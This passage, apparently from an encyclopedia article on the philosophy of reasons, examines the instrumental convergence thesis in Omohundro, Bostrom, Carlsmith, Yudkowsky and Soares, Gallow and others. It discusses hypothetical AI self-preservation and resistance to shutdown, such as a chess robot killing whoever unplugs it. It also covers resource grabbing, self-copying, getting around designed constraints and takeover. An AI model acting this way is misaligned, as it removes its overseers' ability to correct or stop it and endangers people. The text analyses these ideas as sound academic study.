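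There may be a parallel in the theory of knowledge. A pilot correctly calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns of a 50 percent chance that thin air is impairing her reasoning. Her calculations still prove that she has enough fuel, but on one interpretation she is not permitted to rely on them.

If exclusionary reasons exist, a reason to gain resources could be an agent's weightiest reason and still not prevail. For example, the agent may have promised to ignore its own need for computers when it divides up a laboratory's budget.

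Horty replaces numerical weights with a ranking of rules. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) he uses default logic, a formal system for conclusions that hold unless something interferes. A standard example has two rules, that birds fly and that penguins do not. Both apply to a penguin, but the rule about penguins ranks higher because it is more specific, so it defeats the other. Similarly, a fact is a reason for action when it triggers a default rule, and a higher-ranked rule that has also been triggered can defeat the conclusion. Horty also allows rules that change the ranking and rules that remove other rules from consideration, which are a formal counterpart of Raz's exclusionary reasons.

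Broome distinguishes Horty's reasons from pro tanto reasons because Horty's do not figure in weighing explanations. A ranking of rules determines which rule wins but not by how much, and two lower-ranked rules do not automatically defeat a higher-ranked one together. A rule in favor of gaining resources would therefore lose to any higher-ranked rule that applied, such as a rule against theft, and gaining more resources would make no difference unless it changed the ranking.

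### Justifying an act and requiring it

Gert holds that a reason has two kinds of strength. Its justifying strength is how good it is at making an act permissible, and its requiring strength is how good it is at making a permissible act required. Tucker adopts the distinction and gives the example of someone who could either eat out or give the money to a charity that feeds hungry children. We can measure how well the pleasure of the meal justifies eating out by asking how many children the money could feed before eating out became wrong. We can measure how well it requires eating out by asking how many the money could feed while eating out was still compulsory. Tucker thinks eating out is permissible even if the money would feed five children, but not required even if it would feed only one. The pleasure of the meal is therefore much better at justifying than at requiring.

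On this view, an act is permissible if the justifying weight in its favor is at least as great as the requiring weight in favor of the alternative. Suppose that someone can save a child from a burning building only by suffering severe burns. The encyclopedia entry assigns these weights for illustration:

| Reason | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Standing by avoids severe burns | 500 | 5 |
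| Going in saves the child | 100 | 100 |

Standing by is permissible because 500 is more than 100, and going in is permissible because 100 is more than 5. Neither act is required, which fits the common opinion that going in would be heroic. A single balance scale cannot represent the case, because one pan can go down only as far as the other goes up. Tucker therefore uses two scales, one to show whether the act is permissible and one to show whether the alternative is.

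Sergio Tenenbaum objects that this would let people switch between options arbitrarily. Tucker concedes that someone who thinks we must always do the best we can does not need two kinds of weight. The case for two rests on the intuition that people often have several permissible options, some better than others.

If Gert is right, a reason to gain resources might justify an agent in pursuing them without requiring it to. An agent with no strong reason against pursuing them could then still rationally choose not to.

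### Choices with more than two options

Most choices involve more than two options, and a reason can have different weights against different alternatives. In Frances Kamm's "Café or Kid" case, a variant of the earlier story about the promise to meet a friend, saving the child means suffering severe burns. The person can save the child, go to the café and keep the promise, or stand and watch. Standing by would be permissible if the only alternative were to save the child, but it is not permissible when the person could go to the café instead. This is puzzling, because the reason to save the child is much stronger than the reason to keep the promise.

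The puzzle disappears if we compare the options in pairs. Avoiding the burns is a very weighty reason to stand by rather than save the child, but no reason to stand by rather than go to the café, since going to the café also avoids the burns. Philosophers call a reason "contrastive" if its weight depends on the alternative in this way. Reasons to acquire a resource are often contrastive. Owning a computer may be much better than having none, but only slightly better than borrowing one.

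Options also have to be specific enough to compare. For example, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review, but if he accepts, he will never write it. It is hard to say whether he may accept, because "accepting" covers both accepting and writing the review and accepting without writing it. According to maximalism, reasons apply primarily to fully specified options, and a less specific option is permissible only if some permissible, fully specified option includes it. "Acquiring more computers" is unspecific in the same way, since an agent could buy, rent or steal them. A strong reason for one of these does not show that there is a strong reason for the others.

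### When no option wins

Two ordinary weights can be related in only three ways: the first is greater, the second is greater, or they are equal. Chang argues that reasons can be related in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Suppose someone is choosing between a career in philosophy and a career in law, and neither is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, another $100 a year for the philosopher would make philosophy the better choice. But the choice seems just as hard with the extra money. Chang concludes that the two careers are comparable, but not precisely enough to be equal.

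Miriam Schoenfield objects that parity conflicts with standard decision theory. Tucker argues in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons* that parity cannot replace the distinction between justifying and requiring weight. Parity can explain why two options are both permissible when neither is better, but in the burning building, standing by still seems permissible even though saving the child is better.

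When resources are on a par with a very different good, such as friendship, the reason to gain resources neither outweighs the competing reason nor is outweighed by it, and slightly more resources would not change this. An observer who knew everything about the agent's reasons could not predict which option it would choose.

### Weighing as expected utility

Michael Titelbaum has suggested that decision theory, if true, would threaten the idea of weighing reasons. Tucker thinks decision theory is a perfect example of weighing reasons, and offers two ways to describe expected utility in terms of reasons. Each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability could be a reason, or the possible outcomes could be the reasons, with uncertainty reducing their weight.

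Broome would describe the same calculation differently, though the verdict would be the same. If someone ought to do an act because it is the best of the alternatives, he thinks that the explanation involves weighing how good or bad the features of each alternative are, and that the only reason is then a pro toto reason, namely that the act is best. He accepts that this may be convertible into a weighing explanation.

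Suppose an agent values only digits of pi, and values each digit equally. It can start computing at once on its present machine, which will yield 100 digits, or first seek better hardware. If the search succeeds, it will end up with 150 digits, as many as if it had owned the hardware from the start. If the search fails, the lost time will leave it with 60. The table shows the expected number of digits for two probabilities of success, and includes a third option, renting hardware, which may or may not be available to the agent.

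| Option | Success | Failure | Expected digits, chance 0.8 | Expected digits, chance 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute now | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seek better hardware | 150 | 60 | (0.8 × 150) + (0.2 × 60) = 132 | (0.4 × 150) + (0.6 × 60) = 96 |
| Rent better hardware | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

If the agent cannot rent the hardware, it should seek it when the chance of success is 0.8 and compute at once when the chance is 0.4. The two options are equally good when 150p + 60(1 − p) = 100, where p is the chance of success. This gives 90p = 40, so p is 4/9, or about 0.44.

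These totals combine a reason for seeking the hardware with a reason against it. Compared with computing now, the agent would gain 50 digits if it succeeded and lose 40 if it failed. If the chance of success is 0.8, the reason for seeking has a weight of 0.8 × 50 = 40 and the reason against has a weight of 0.2 × 40 = 8, so seeking is better by 32. If the chance is 0.4, the weights are 20 and 24, so seeking is worse by 4. The agent still has a reason to seek the hardware in the second case, but it is half as strong as in the first, and the slightly stronger reason against seeking outweighs it.

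The second case also shows how double counting can reverse a verdict. Someone might count 20 for the extra digits and another 20 for the better hardware, which would make seeking appear to win by 40 to 24. But the hardware is worth nothing to this agent apart from the digits, so the correct total is 20, which is less than 24.

If the agent can rent hardware and be sure of 140 digits, renting is better than seeking even when seeking has a 0.8 chance of success. The reason for seeking is now contrastive. Compared with renting, success would gain the agent only 10 digits and failure would lose it 80, so the expected gain is 8 digits and the expected loss is 16. Seeking would be the best option only if its chance of success were more than 8/9.

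In every version, owning the better hardware would be worth 50 digits more to the agent than having only its present machine. The versions differ only in the chance of success and the alternatives, but these differences change whether the agent should pursue the hardware. The example therefore illustrates Gallow's point that a thing can be worth having but not worth pursuing.

The answer also depends on the exact content of the goal, even among agents that all want digits of pi and face the same odds. Suppose an agent only wants to reach 100 digits and does not care about any beyond that. Computing now is certain to achieve this, so seeking hardware is a mistake unless it is also certain to succeed. If the agent instead needs 120 digits and cannot rent, computing now is certain to fail, so seeking hardware is the better choice if it has any chance of success.

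### What expected utility leaves out

Expected utility theory assigns each act a single number, so any two acts can be compared. Either one has a higher expected utility or the two are exactly equal, in which case the slightest improvement to one makes it better. This rules out parity, where two acts are comparable but neither is better, and a slight improvement to one may not make it better. A decision theorist could drop the assumption that an agent's preferences rank every pair of outcomes, but then the agent would no longer have the single utility function that the calculation uses.

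Exclusion is also hard to express in a utility calculation. In the espresso machine example, if we gave keeping the promise a high utility, the promise would outweigh the enjoyment, whereas Raz meant that it excludes the enjoyment as a reason. If we removed the machine from the options, we would also rule out buying it for your daughter's sake, which the promise allows. The calculation assigns values to actions, and to represent exclusion it would also have to distinguish between the reasons for which someone might do them.

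Expected utility theory also does not distinguish the weight that justifies an act from the weight that requires it. In the standard theory, the act with the highest expected utility is the only rational choice unless another act ties with it. The theory is therefore one of the views on which people must always do the best they can. Tucker says one kind of weight is enough for such views.

The totals also don't show why an option lost. Suppose the new hardware is incompatible with the agent's software, so finding it would yield no extra digits. Seeking it then scores less than 100, just as it did when the chance of success was 0.4. In the earlier case, a stronger reason outweighed the reason to seek the hardware, whereas here the incompatibility undercuts that reason. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look separately at the possible gain, which was 20 digits before and is now zero.

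These omissions matter least for an agent like the one in the example. Its only goal is measured in digits of pi, so any two outcomes are comparable, and a promise matters to it only if keeping or breaking it affects the number of digits. The omissions matter more for an agent with several final goals, because its utility function has to state how many digits of pi are worth one unit of something else. If two of its goals are on a par, there is no exact number to state.

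## Which kind of reason the thesis attributes to agents

An agent with a reason to seek better hardware may still have more reason to carry on with the hardware it has. The claim that almost any agent has reason to acquire resources could therefore mean that some consideration favors doing so, or that almost any agent should do so on balance. The papers that introduced the instrumental convergence thesis are mainly about how machines would behave, and they do not consistently use either meaning. Their qualifications are the best evidence of the intended meaning. "To some degree" and "other things equal" suggest a pro tanto reason, whereas "will pursue" is a prediction, which goes further than a claim about what an agent ought to do.

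### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro calls drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he describes them as tendencies "which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them". The later wording is closer to the idea of a pro tanto reason, which is still present when a stronger reason defeats it, whereas on the earlier wording a counteracted tendency is no longer present.

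Omohundro's main example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. It can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent that. Omohundro predicts that it would kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function "gives a negative weight to murder". This explanation assumes that the robot weighs considerations against each other. If its utility function did give murder a negative weight, the robot would still have a reason to kill the roboticist, but it might have a stronger reason not to. Omohundro's remedy, adding "prosocial terms" to the utility function, works in the same way.

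An agent's own goal can give it reason not to act on a drive, even though the word "explicitly" suggests that a drive prevails unless a designer builds in something to oppose it. In the earlier example, an agent that wants digits of pi has a 0.4 chance of finding better hardware, but it expects more digits if it computes at once. No designer has counteracted its drive to acquire resources, yet it doesn't search for hardware because searching would take time away from computing. Omohundro does mention costs in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript he posted in 2009, where he expects an AI to remove its own irrationalities if doing so is not too expensive.

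Most of the talk consists of flat predictions, such as that the chess robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. Omohundro had only ten minutes, which may explain why he gives few qualifications. He does give three exceptions to the rule that an AI will want to preserve its utility function. An AI might value the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, in which case changing the function is the best way to satisfy it. It might save storage space by deleting parts of the function that it never expects to use. Or it might deter enemies by giving itself a desire to retaliate and letting them see this, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman.

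These exceptions work in different ways. The AI that wants its stored function to read zero lacks the usual reason to preserve it, because preserving it would not serve its goal. Omohundro later describes a very poor system that lets a marketer pay it to change its goals so that it promotes the marketer's products. This system does have a reason to keep its current goals, since it will do less for them after the change. But it can do little for them without money, so the reason to accept the payment is stronger.

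Another passage in the talk shows how an opposing reason can fail to stop a drive. Omohundro imagines engineers who give an AI a revulsion to changing its own code, and he expects the AI to respond by building other agents to run the improved code. The revulsion counts against self-modification but not against other ways of getting the same benefit.

Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He notes that filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for people with very different aims, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes a similar point about plane tickets. A traveler buys a ticket because it will get them where they want to go. They don't need a separate urge to buy tickets, let alone one that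 operates even when they don't want to travel. If convergent means are like this, an agent pursues one only when it expects the means to serve its goals, and a "drive" adds nothing to that instrumental reason.

### Bostrom's three statements of the thesis

Bostrom states the thesis three times, with different strengths. In the abstract of *The Superintelligent Will*, he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals" because they have instrumental reasons to do so. When he introduces the thesis in the body of the paper, he writes that some instrumental goals are likely to be pursued by "almost any intelligent agent". In the formal statement, he writes "many intelligent agents" instead. "Many" is much weaker than "almost any", because many agents could pursue a means even if most did not.

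All three versions are about what agents will do, but Bostrom supports them with claims about what would help agents. In the formal statement, he joins the two kinds of claim with "implying". The claim before that word, Goal Realization, compares having a thing with not having it. It does not compare pursuing the thing with the agent's other options. Bostrom's own examples include agents that rationally do without a convergent means, so he probably did not mean that the first claim logically entails the second. He may have meant that the usefulness of these things makes agents likely to pursue them.

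In the rest of the paper he often writes as if the reasons were pro tanto. He thinks agents that place no final value on survival would still care about it instrumentally "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. The phrase "to some degree" describes the weight of a reason, since a verdict about what to do does not come in degrees.

Bostrom also discusses how strong the reasons for cognitive enhancement are. An agent whose beliefs violate the rules of probability could accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Bostrom denies that this gives every agent a strong reason to make its beliefs consistent, because an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker, has little to lose. He then lists considerations against acquiring knowledge and intelligence, including the effort involved and the availability of other people's expertise, and calls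 them "countervailing reasons". The phrase suggests that they outweigh the original reason, but some of them weaken it instead. The effort of learning is a reason against learning, whereas a reliable adviser makes the agent's own knowledge less useful. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock and has less use for it.

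Bostrom says outright that technology involves a tradeoff between benefits and costs. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have had good instrumental reasons to do so, even though the looms made textile production more efficient. He concludes that better technology is a widely convergent goal only in a special sense, in which some specified agent's final values determine what counts as a cost or a benefit. This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful for prediction, because an observer who does not know an agent's values does not know which technologies are better in this sense.

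Even a superintelligent agent with no rivals could have reasons not to develop a technology, and Bostrom lists several in a footnote. The agent might foresee no use for the technology, in which case it has no instrumental reason to develop it. It might foresee a use but find that development would take too many resources, in which case it has a reason to develop the technology but a stronger reason not to. It might also fear that the technology would threaten the agent's stability, or have a final value that forbids some kinds of research. Or it might have made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, which still holds even though the technology would now be convenient. Such a commitment resembles Raz's exclusionary reasons, which can prevail without outweighing the reasons they exclude.

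### Where Bostrom argues for a verdict

Bostrom argues, however, that for some agents the reasons for pursuing resources would outweigh the reasons against. The clearest case is a superintelligent agent without serious rivals that has learned to build self-replicating spacecraft. It would need to launch only one successful probe to gradually colonize much of the observable universe. Bostrom argues that this would be worthwhile even if the extra resources had only marginal value to the agent. For example, an agent that cared only about what happens on its home planet could use them to calculate better ways of running the planet, or to defend it. A weak reason for acquiring resources is enough for this argument if the reasons against are weaker still.

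Bostrom limits this argument to certain circumstances. He thinks that agents without cheap space travel, or agents competing with others of similar power, may often find it not worth investing in more resources. He also says that an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly "at least" in the special case where its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. The usefulness of resources and intelligence is the same kind of reason in all these cases, but Bostrom can say that it would prevail in some of them because the circumstances differ.

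Bostrom's conclusion contains both pro tanto and all-things-considered claims. He writes that an agent whose only goal is to calculate pi would "in many situations" have a convergent instrumental reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats. This attributes a reason to the agent but leaves open whether that reason prevails. He then says that if the agent came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn". This second claim compares the results of two options, so it is about what the agent has most reason to do overall. It is hard to dispute for an agent that cares only about digits, but Bostrom does not say how often such an agent would expect more digits from destroying humanity.

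He introduces these claims by warning that we "cannot blithely assume" that such an agent would limit itself in ways that spare human interests. A pro tanto reason is enough to support this warning. If an agent has a real reason to take resources that people need, it would be rash to assume that it won't take them, unless we have some ground for thinking that other reasons will prevail.

Just before the conclusion, Bostrom adds that an agent's behavior may not be easy to predict even if it has convergent reasons and recognizes them. His explanation is that a superintelligent agent may find ways of pursuing the convergent means that would not occur to people, not that other reasons could outweigh the convergent ones. He says observers can predict that the agent would pursue those means, but not how, so the caveat still includes the prediction in the paper's abstract.

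### Carlsmith's incentives

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith applies the thesis to misaligned AI systems, whose objectives lead them to behave in ways their designers did not intend. He considers highly capable systems that make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. If such a system plans in pursuit of a problematic objective, then "in general and by default, we should expect" it to be less than fully aligned with respect to power-seeking. This is a prediction, like the one in Bostrom's abstract, but Carlsmith supports it with a claim about pro tanto reasons. He argues that because power is useful for achieving objectives, the system will generally have incentives, "other things equal", to gain and maintain it.

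The prediction is weaker than it may sound. Carlsmith counts a system as fully aligned with respect to power-seeking only if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways. A single such input makes the system less than fully aligned, so it could fit the prediction without ever seeking power on the inputs it actually receives. A pro tanto reason provides much of the support this prediction needs, because the reason has to outweigh opposing reasons in only one possible situation. An argument that real systems will cause a catastrophe would need the reason to outweigh them in situations those systems encounter.

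Carlsmith uses an example about money to answer the objection that many people are not particularly power-hungry. Most people have little reason to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. The money is equally useful in both cases, and only the effort and the chance of success differ. Carlsmith takes this to show that human behavior is compatible with the thesis, since almost everyone would seek some kinds of power if it were easy enough to get. Gallow, who would not try to become a billionaire, uses a similar observation to argue that we can't infer that an agent will pursue something from the fact that it would be useful. They could agree about what people would do and still disagree about whether it supports the thesis, because Carlsmith defends a link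 between planning and power-seeking that appears in some circumstances, while Gallow asks what an agent is likely to do in a given decision.

Carlsmith calls the thesis an empirical claim and describes two ways in which a misaligned system might not seek power. An AI that manages an electrical grid might plan to send electricity to only one of the two towns it is supposed to supply, but never consider plans that involve gaining power. It could then have a reason to seek power without acting on that reason. Or it might consider such plans and find that they score very badly by its own criteria, so that the balance of its reasons is against them.

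Carlsmith also reports an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or for finding the hiders, but they learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps. The hiders locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could have used them to get over the barriers. This is evidence that agents can learn to pursue something merely because it is useful. It is weaker evidence about what agents do when they also have strong reasons against pursuing it, because the rewards depended only on hiding and seeking, and he notes that the researchers were not trying to discourage the agents from seizing objects.

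Carlsmith says his argument depends on whether we are justified in expecting a system to seek power by default when three conditions hold: the system would be planning in pursuit of a problematic objective in some circumstance, seeking power there would promote that objective, and the system is in a position to recognize this. He worries that the concepts of planning and awareness may be too loose to support such predictions, but "promote" is also ambiguous. If it means power would help to some extent, the condition is easy to meet, but the system might have a better option. If it means seeking power would serve the objective better than any alternative, a rational system that recognized this would seek power, but showing that power is useful does not establish that the condition holds.

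### More recent statements

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the boldest predictions. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that the thesis allows "relatively easy calls about what ASIs [artificial superintelligences] will do in practice", because certain strategies are useful for almost any goal. They add "all else equal" to some of the preferences they attribute to an ASI, such as its preference for faster plans over slower ones, but not to their overall forecast that the likely outcomes for an AI with these incentives are "reliably bad for humans".

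Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI with a driver. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them sometimes need to stop for fuel. The analogy works well for means that an agent cannot do without. A driver with an empty tank has a decisive reason to stop if they want to complete the journey. But a driver with enough fuel to get there may have only a slight reason to buy more, and no reason to buy the filling station. They expect an AI to go further because they also assume that it would have a very large number of strange preferences, some of which no amount of resources would fully satisfy. They assume too that keeping people happy, alive and free would not be the best way to fulfil any of these preferences. Their forecast that an AI would take resources from people depends heavily on these assumptions about its goals, as well as on its having a reason to acquire resources.

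Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini are more cautious. They define the instrumental convergence thesis as the claim that certain subgoals are useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals. They say "a wide variety" because resources and influence are less helpful for some goals, such as doing nothing. They then add that, given this thesis, "we might expect" sufficiently advanced AI systems with goals to pursue these subgoals. The thesis as they define it supports this prediction but does not include it. Thorstad finds that other recent papers define the thesis similarly, then assume or argue that agents will pursue what is useful to them.

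### How Gallow and Thorstad divide the thesis

As a result, two people can both accept "instrumental convergence" and be committed to different claims. Gallow and Thorstad both respond by separating claims about what would be useful to agents from claims about what agents would pursue, but they divide the thesis differently.

Gallow's rational pursuit claim is about what it is rational to pursue, whereas Thorstad's Goal Pursuit is about what agents will do. If an agent reasons badly, Goal Pursuit could be false even if the rational pursuit claim is true. Goal Pursuit could also be true and the rational pursuit claim false, because agents could pursue power out of habit, or because their training rewarded it, when it would not serve their goals. Gallow moves from rationality to behavior by assuming an ideally rational agent, which does what it is rational to do.

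Gallow also warns about the common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to achieve something. This could mean that having the thing would be valuable to the AI, or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue it. Gallow accuses people who use the phrase of establishing the first, easier claim and then relying on the second. Carlsmith's "incentives, other things equal" falls between the two meanings. It describes a reason to seek power, not just the value of having it, but does not imply that seeking power would be rational on balance.

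Neither division has a separate place for the intermediate claim that agents have a pro tanto reason to pursue the convergent means. Bostrom relies on this claim when he says that an agent's ability to help achieve its goal later on "creates an instrumental reason" for the agent to try to survive. Something can be good to have without there being a reason to pursue it, because the agent may have no way to get it. If the agent has some prospect of success, it normally has a reason to try, but the reason can be weak.

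The meaning of "likely" also varies. When testing the rational pursuit claim, Gallow counts an act as convergent if an agent with random desires is more likely to choose it than if every option were equally likely. With five options, the probability need only exceed 20 percent. Tarsney paraphrases the usual idea more strongly, as the claim that a rational agent with random goals would be more likely than not to pursue the means in question. The two standards coincide when there are only two options.

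Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about how far agents would go in pursuing their goals. Bostrom comes close to this claim when he speaks of "unlimited" resources in his conclusion, but he says only that the agent would have a reason to acquire them in many situations, and that reason can still be weak.

The table lists the five claims and the texts that assert or formulate them.

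| Claim | What it states | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Having certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. | Bostrom's formal statement, before "implying"; the definition in Bales and colleagues |
| Pro tanto reason to pursue | Agents with a wide range of goals have a genuine reason to pursue those things, which other reasons can outweigh. | Bostrom on survival and in the conclusion; Carlsmith's argument from incentives |
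| Rational pursuit claim | Pursuing those things is likely to be instrumentally rational, on balance, for an agent with unknown goals. | Gallow and Tarsney, who formulate it in order to test it; Bostrom argues for a version limited to superintelligent agents without rivals |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely in fact to pursue those things. | Bostrom's abstract, and the formal statement after "implying"; Omohundro's talk; Carlsmith's definition, for misaligned systems and some possible inputs |
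| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They are likely to pursue those things to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. | Yudkowsky and Soares, for superintelligent AI that does not care about people; Thorstad, who formulates it in order to criticize the arguments for it |

### Whether the thesis is about reasons or behavior

There is a good case for reading the thesis as a claim about pro tanto reasons. The general argument for the thesis, that certain things are useful for many goals, doesn't support anything stronger. This reading also fits Bostrom's qualifications, because agents that have a reason to pursue these means can be expected to have countervailing reasons too. If he had meant that every agent with a suitable goal should pursue these means on balance, those countervailing reasons would be counterexamples to the thesis.

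But this reading makes the thesis much less interesting. A spare screwdriver would be of some use to agents with many different goals, but nobody would conclude from this that superintelligent machines are likely to collect screwdrivers. Bostrom also introduces convergent reasons as a way to predict the behavior of an agent whose goals are unknown, and Omohundro, Carlsmith, and Yudkowsky and Soares all use the thesis for the same purpose. If the thesis implies nothing about behavior, it cannot be used this way.

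A third reading relies on the word "default". Omohundro's "unless" and Carlsmith's "by default" both suggest that agents will act on the convergent reasons unless something special stops them, and Tarsney likewise says the thesis claims a "default tendency". On this reading, the thesis combines a pro tanto reason with a further claim that the reasons against pursuit are usually weaker or missing. This is probably closest to what these writers believe, since it fits both their qualifications and their predictions. But the usefulness of the means supports only the claim that agents have a pro tanto reason. The further claim needs evidence about the drawbacks of pursuit and what else the agent could do. Bostrom offers some when he argues that space probes would become cheap, as do Yudkowsky and Soares when they argue that an AI would have insatiable preferences.

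Shulman raised this issue early, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), which argues that the drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. A lower chance of success also gives the AI less motive to attack instead of cooperating. Shulman therefore compares whole options, weighing the expected utility of conflict against that of cooperation. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith similarly asks what it would take for a takeover attempt to be rational from the AI's perspective. One requirement is that the AI's overall incentives favor the attempt.

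On the default reading, a particular agent may have no convergent reason. An agent whose only goal is to do nothing, for example, has no reason to pursue more resources. The thesis covers a wide range of goals but not all of them, so an observer who does not know an agent's goal cannot be sure that the thesis covers it. For that observer, the fact that the agent could gain more resources is only a prima facie reason, in Kagan's sense, for the agent to pursue them.

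## When a convergent reason is only apparent

An observer who knows little about an agent may suppose that it has a reason to gain more resources, then discover that it has none. The resources might not help with the agent's goal, or they might be useful but impossible to get. If the observer instead discovers that the agent has something better to do, the agent still has a reason to gain the resources.

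### Useful things that no pursuit would secure

Bostrom notes that the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so its more distant regions will eventually move permanently out of reach. The matter in those regions would be as useful as nearby matter to an agent that calculates digits of pi. But once that matter is out of reach, the agent has no reason to pursue it, because no effort could secure it.

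Even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent normally has a reason to pursue it only if doing so could help to secure it. Occasionally a pursuit serves a goal even though it cannot succeed, as when a runner with no hope of winning a race gets fit by training for it. Otherwise, an agent has no reason to pursue something it cannot get. But agents usually have some chance of success, so when a convergent reason is only apparent, it is usually because the means, such as power, would not serve the agent's goal.

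*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's final goals without serving the whole set. Suppose an agent wants to calculate digits of pi and also wants to obey an order to shut down at midnight. Staying on would produce more digits but break the order. On the standard view of instrumental reasons, promoting one goal is enough to give the agent a genuine reason to stay on, though the order may outweigh it. An observer who knew only about the goal of calculating digits would be right about that reason but could still be wrong that survival serves the agent's goals taken together.

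### Three agents without the usual reasons

Gallow describes three agents for which it would be irrational to pursue some of the means on Bostrom's list. The explanation differs in each case.

An agent whose only goal is to end its own existence, and who can do so immediately, has no reason to survive, because survival would not help it achieve anything it wants. The usual reason to survive depends on having a goal that the agent can do more to achieve later. This agent has no such goal, so the reason is absent rather than outweighed or cancelled. But if the agent also had to delete a backup copy that it could not access until tomorrow, it would have a reason to survive until then.

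Another agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. Pressing either button gives it the sole goal of pressing the other one as often as possible. At present it wants to press the left button. If it has ten turns and always presses the button it currently wants to press, it will alternate between them and press the left button five times. To keep its present goal throughout, it would have to press the right button every time, so it would never press the left one.

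Gallow concludes that this agent has no instrumental reason to preserve its goal. An agent normally has a reason to keep its goal because it will then continue to act on it. This agent can keep its goal only by not acting on it, which undercuts the usual reason. Keeping the goal for one more turn would not help, because if the agent pressed the right button first and then alternated, it would still press the left one five times. If it could block the buttons' effect on its goals, however, it would have a genuine reason to do so, because it could then press the left button on all ten turns.

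The third agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gallow says that it does not need to improve its own intelligence, develop technology or hoard resources, and that doing so would only delay the milk. Whether it has a reason to do these things depends on the details. If it already knows the quickest route and nothing could speed up the trip, it has no reason to get better equipment. But suppose a faster vehicle would cut the trip from 20 minutes to 15 but take 10 minutes to get. The five minutes saved are a real reason to get the vehicle, but the ten minutes lost outweigh it. If the agent could get the vehicle in two minutes, it should do so.

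Gallow also proves a general result about single decisions. If two acts have different expected consequences, each is the more rational choice under infinitely many possible sets of desires. So no means is the rational choice for every possible agent. Gallow grants that this does not count against the convergence thesis, which says only that agents are likely to pursue certain means. Still, the cases show that an observer needs to know something about an agent's goal and options before inferring that the agent has a reason to pursue a means on the convergent list.

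### Coherence and information without a use

The sure-loss bets that Bostrom discusses show how a means that sounds useful to everyone may be useless. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance of no rain. A bookmaker offers it two tickets at 55 cents each, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. Both look like bargains to the agent, but if it buys both, it pays $1.10 and is certain to get back only a dollar.

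Bostrom denies that such bets provide "strong general instrumental reasons" to remove every incoherence, and his denial covers two cases. An agent's policy of never betting undercuts this reason to be coherent, though incoherent beliefs might still harm the agent in other ways. An agent that does bet but will probably never meet a cunning bookmaker has a weak reason to be coherent, which the effort of checking all its beliefs may outweigh.

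The same goes for information. Decision theorists measure its value by how much better an agent can expect to do if it has the information when it chooses. In the standard models this value is never negative, so information looks like a good candidate for a convergent means. But Bostrom points out that information has no value if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions. An agent that would take the same route regardless of the traffic report has no instrumental reason to listen to it. He adds that the standard models assume that agents do not value knowledge for its own sake and that others cannot see what these agents know.

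### Extreme resources rather than what?

Sharadin argues that the most worrying convergent reason, a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources, is also merely apparent for many goals. The argument starts from the usual definition of promotion, on which an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. This definition leaves out the baseline for comparison.

One suggestion is to judge whether an act promotes a goal by comparing it with doing nothing. Sharadin replies with the case of Artie, who will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing, because any attempt to follow up on his application will ruin it. Doing nothing clearly promotes Artie's goal, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does.

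Another suggestion is to compare the probability of success just after the act with the probability just before. Once Artie has a job, he wants tenure. His chance of tenure is 0.95 if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes sporadically and 0.001 if he never publishes. Artie is conscientious, so the probabilities that he will adopt these plans are 0.88, 0.1 and 0.02 respectively. Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is (0.88 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.75) + (0.02 × 0.001), or about 0.911. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 0.75, so on this view it would set his goal back. Sharadin finds this absurd, because Artie has at least some reason to publish sporadically, even if he has more reason to publish regularly.

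Sharadin solves this by making promotion contrastive. An act promotes a goal only compared with some alternative, and it does so if and only if the goal is more likely given that act than given the alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Instrumental reasons then become contrastive too. For example, Sharadin claims that someone called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever he wants. This is less alarming once the contrast is explicit, since Brett has a reason to do this rather than cook and eat poison. This reason makes him a danger to others only if he is likely to face that choice.

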